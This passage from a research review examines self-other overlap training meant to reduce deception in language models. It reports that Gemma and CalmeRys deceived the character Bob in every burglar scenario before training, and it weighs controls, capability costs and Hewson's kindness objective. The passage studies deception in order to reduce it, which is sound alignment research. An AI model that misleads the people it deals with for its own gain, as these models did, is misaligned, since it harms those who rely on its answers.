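These reductions are large, and in the two bigger models they carried over to new stories. The models' general ability declined only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational skill, Gemma's score fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5, while Mistral's hardly changed.

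It is less clear that a closer match between self and other activity caused the drop in deception. The average difference between the two fell by 27% in Mistral and by 47% in CalmeRys. In Gemma, this difference didn't change, although deception fell by more than 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured a different set of layers in Gemma, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

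A model that suggests a room to itself should choose the one with the expensive object. Making its response to Bob more like its response to itself leads to the honest answer, but so would learning to name that room whoever is asking. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers might have the same effect, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods. Vaiana, replying to criticism on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the researchers should probably make this comparison in future. He argued that the methods are still very different, because overlap training only requires two outputs to be similar, without specifying what they should be.

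That is a real difference, since the models became more honest without being shown an honest answer. Another control could be to train a model on pairs about two other people, such as Bob and Alice. If deception fell just as much, the match between *self* and other would not explain the reduction.

Reduced deception is also weak evidence that a model will help others. In the story, an honest answer benefits Bob at the model's expense, so it is altruistic by a behavioural definition. But Bob had to ask, and the model had to name one of two rooms. An agent can answer every question truthfully and still not help someone in trouble. Honesty can also harm a third party, such as the owner of the house, whose interests are not part of the test. If Bob asked where the owner was hiding, a model that treated Bob's goals as its own would be dangerous.

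### Language models that understand and deceive

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still distinguish their own view from Bob's. The model and Bob had seen the same object in two different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Before the overlap training, all three models answered correctly every time. Afterwards, Mistral and Gemma still did, but CalmeRys's accuracy fell to 95.2%.

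Before training, Gemma and CalmeRys scored perfectly on a test of what Bob believed and deceived him in every burglar story. After training, they scored about as well on the test but rarely deceived him. In these models, the ability to track another's belief was compatible with both high and low rates of deception.

Because every model began with a perfect score, the experiment can't show whether better mindreading would change how a model treats others. A direct test would vary how well a model infers beliefs and goals, keep its instructions and other abilities the same, and measure how often it gives something up to help. Comparing different models, as in the gossip experiments described earlier, isn't a direct test because the models differ in much more than their theory of mind.

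The recipient should also be unable to repay the help, and there should be no witnesses. Otherwise, a model that cooperates more after its theory of mind improves may only have become better at strategy.

Some researchers doubt that theory of mind can be separated from motives in this way. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out that human mindreading developed under pressures such as the need for trust and the risk of being ostracized. They ask whether a machine could have the benefits of theory of mind without reproducing the emotional and motivational conditions behind it, and say it is unclear whether the idea is coherent.

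Simple forms of perspective-taking can clearly exist without concern for others. Labash and colleagues' simulated chimpanzee used what its rival could see only to get more food, and the language models correctly identified Bob's belief while misleading him. This is less certain for abilities such as recognizing what someone implies but doesn't say. A system might need something like a stake in its relationships to do that well, although having such a stake is not the same as caring about the other person.

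### Adding kindness to theory of mind

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, accepts that understanding others isn't enough, and warns that an AI system able to infer people's thoughts could use this against them. The paper therefore proposes two components. A system would first develop theory of mind in stages modelled on human development, from controlling its own movements to simulating what others see, do and feel. It would also have an intrinsic motivation for kindness, which Hewson defines as maximizing the rewards of everyone it knows of, for all time:

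kindness = sum over all known individuals of their expected discounted rewards

The system can't observe these rewards, so Hewson assumes that people's reward functions and ways of choosing actions have something in common with the system's own. Empathic DQN relies on the same assumption, and both approaches risk projection error.

Making kindness the system's only motive would also create a circularity. Its own reward would consist entirely of other people's rewards, so it would have nothing on which to base an estimate of those rewards. It could conclude only that everyone wants everyone else to get what they want. To learn what being hungry or trapped is like for someone, the system would have to have needs of its own, as Yoshida and Man's agents need to maintain their energy level.

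Hewson presents the formula as an example and says people should agree on such an objective democratically. The abstract describes an approach but reports no experiment. The formula explicitly includes kindness, so the proposal doesn't depend on theory of mind to produce it. The formula also weights every known person's reward equally, including that of someone who enjoys hurting others.

### Keeping self and other apart

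An obvious objection to shared representations is that a useful agent has to distinguish itself from others. It needs to remember that it has seen something its user hasn't, and to understand that a request to book a flight for the user isn't a request to travel. Helping depends on the same distinction, as Wyrick's network shows. An agent that couldn't tell another's distress from its own might look after itself first, or try to avoid seeing the other's distress.

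Zhao and colleagues' rescue test doesn't show whether their agent can distinguish its own distress from another agent's. The same units fire for both, and the agent observes only whether they are firing. In the decision phase, only the other agent enters the danger zone, so going to the rescue square is always the right response. If both agents could be in danger, the helper couldn't tell from the signal alone whom to save.

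Carauleanu and colleagues reply that overlap training should remove only the distinctions used for deception. In their game, a second term in the loss keeps the blue agent's movements close to the original agent's, to preserve its skills. They used no such term for the language models, but they compared activity at only one layer and used prompts about one kind of situation. They take the results on Bob's beliefs as evidence that the useful distinctions survived. Vaiana adds that in toy examples a network can reach an overlap loss of nearly zero and still distinguish itself from others.

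These replies show that the training doesn't have to erase the difference between self and other, but they also weaken the argument for the training. If a network can still distinguish self from other when the measured difference between them is almost zero, it may also still be able to treat them differently, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that it will be honest or kind.

Wyrick's results suggest that the pressure to distinguish self from other grows with skill. The networks' average mirror score peaked early in training, when they had just become competent at the game, and then fell steadily as their predictions improved. Wyrick considers the early stage the richest in shared representations. If the same happens in larger systems, designers who want shared representations may have to keep accepting some loss of performance.

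The test of Bob's beliefs also doesn't check whether the model can distinguish what it wants from what Bob wants, which is the distinction that matters most for helping. In every burglar story the two want the same object, so a model that answers as if Bob were itself gives the right answer. If Bob wanted the cheap object instead and asked for a room recommendation, a model that had learned to tell him what it would tell itself would send him to the room with the expensive object.
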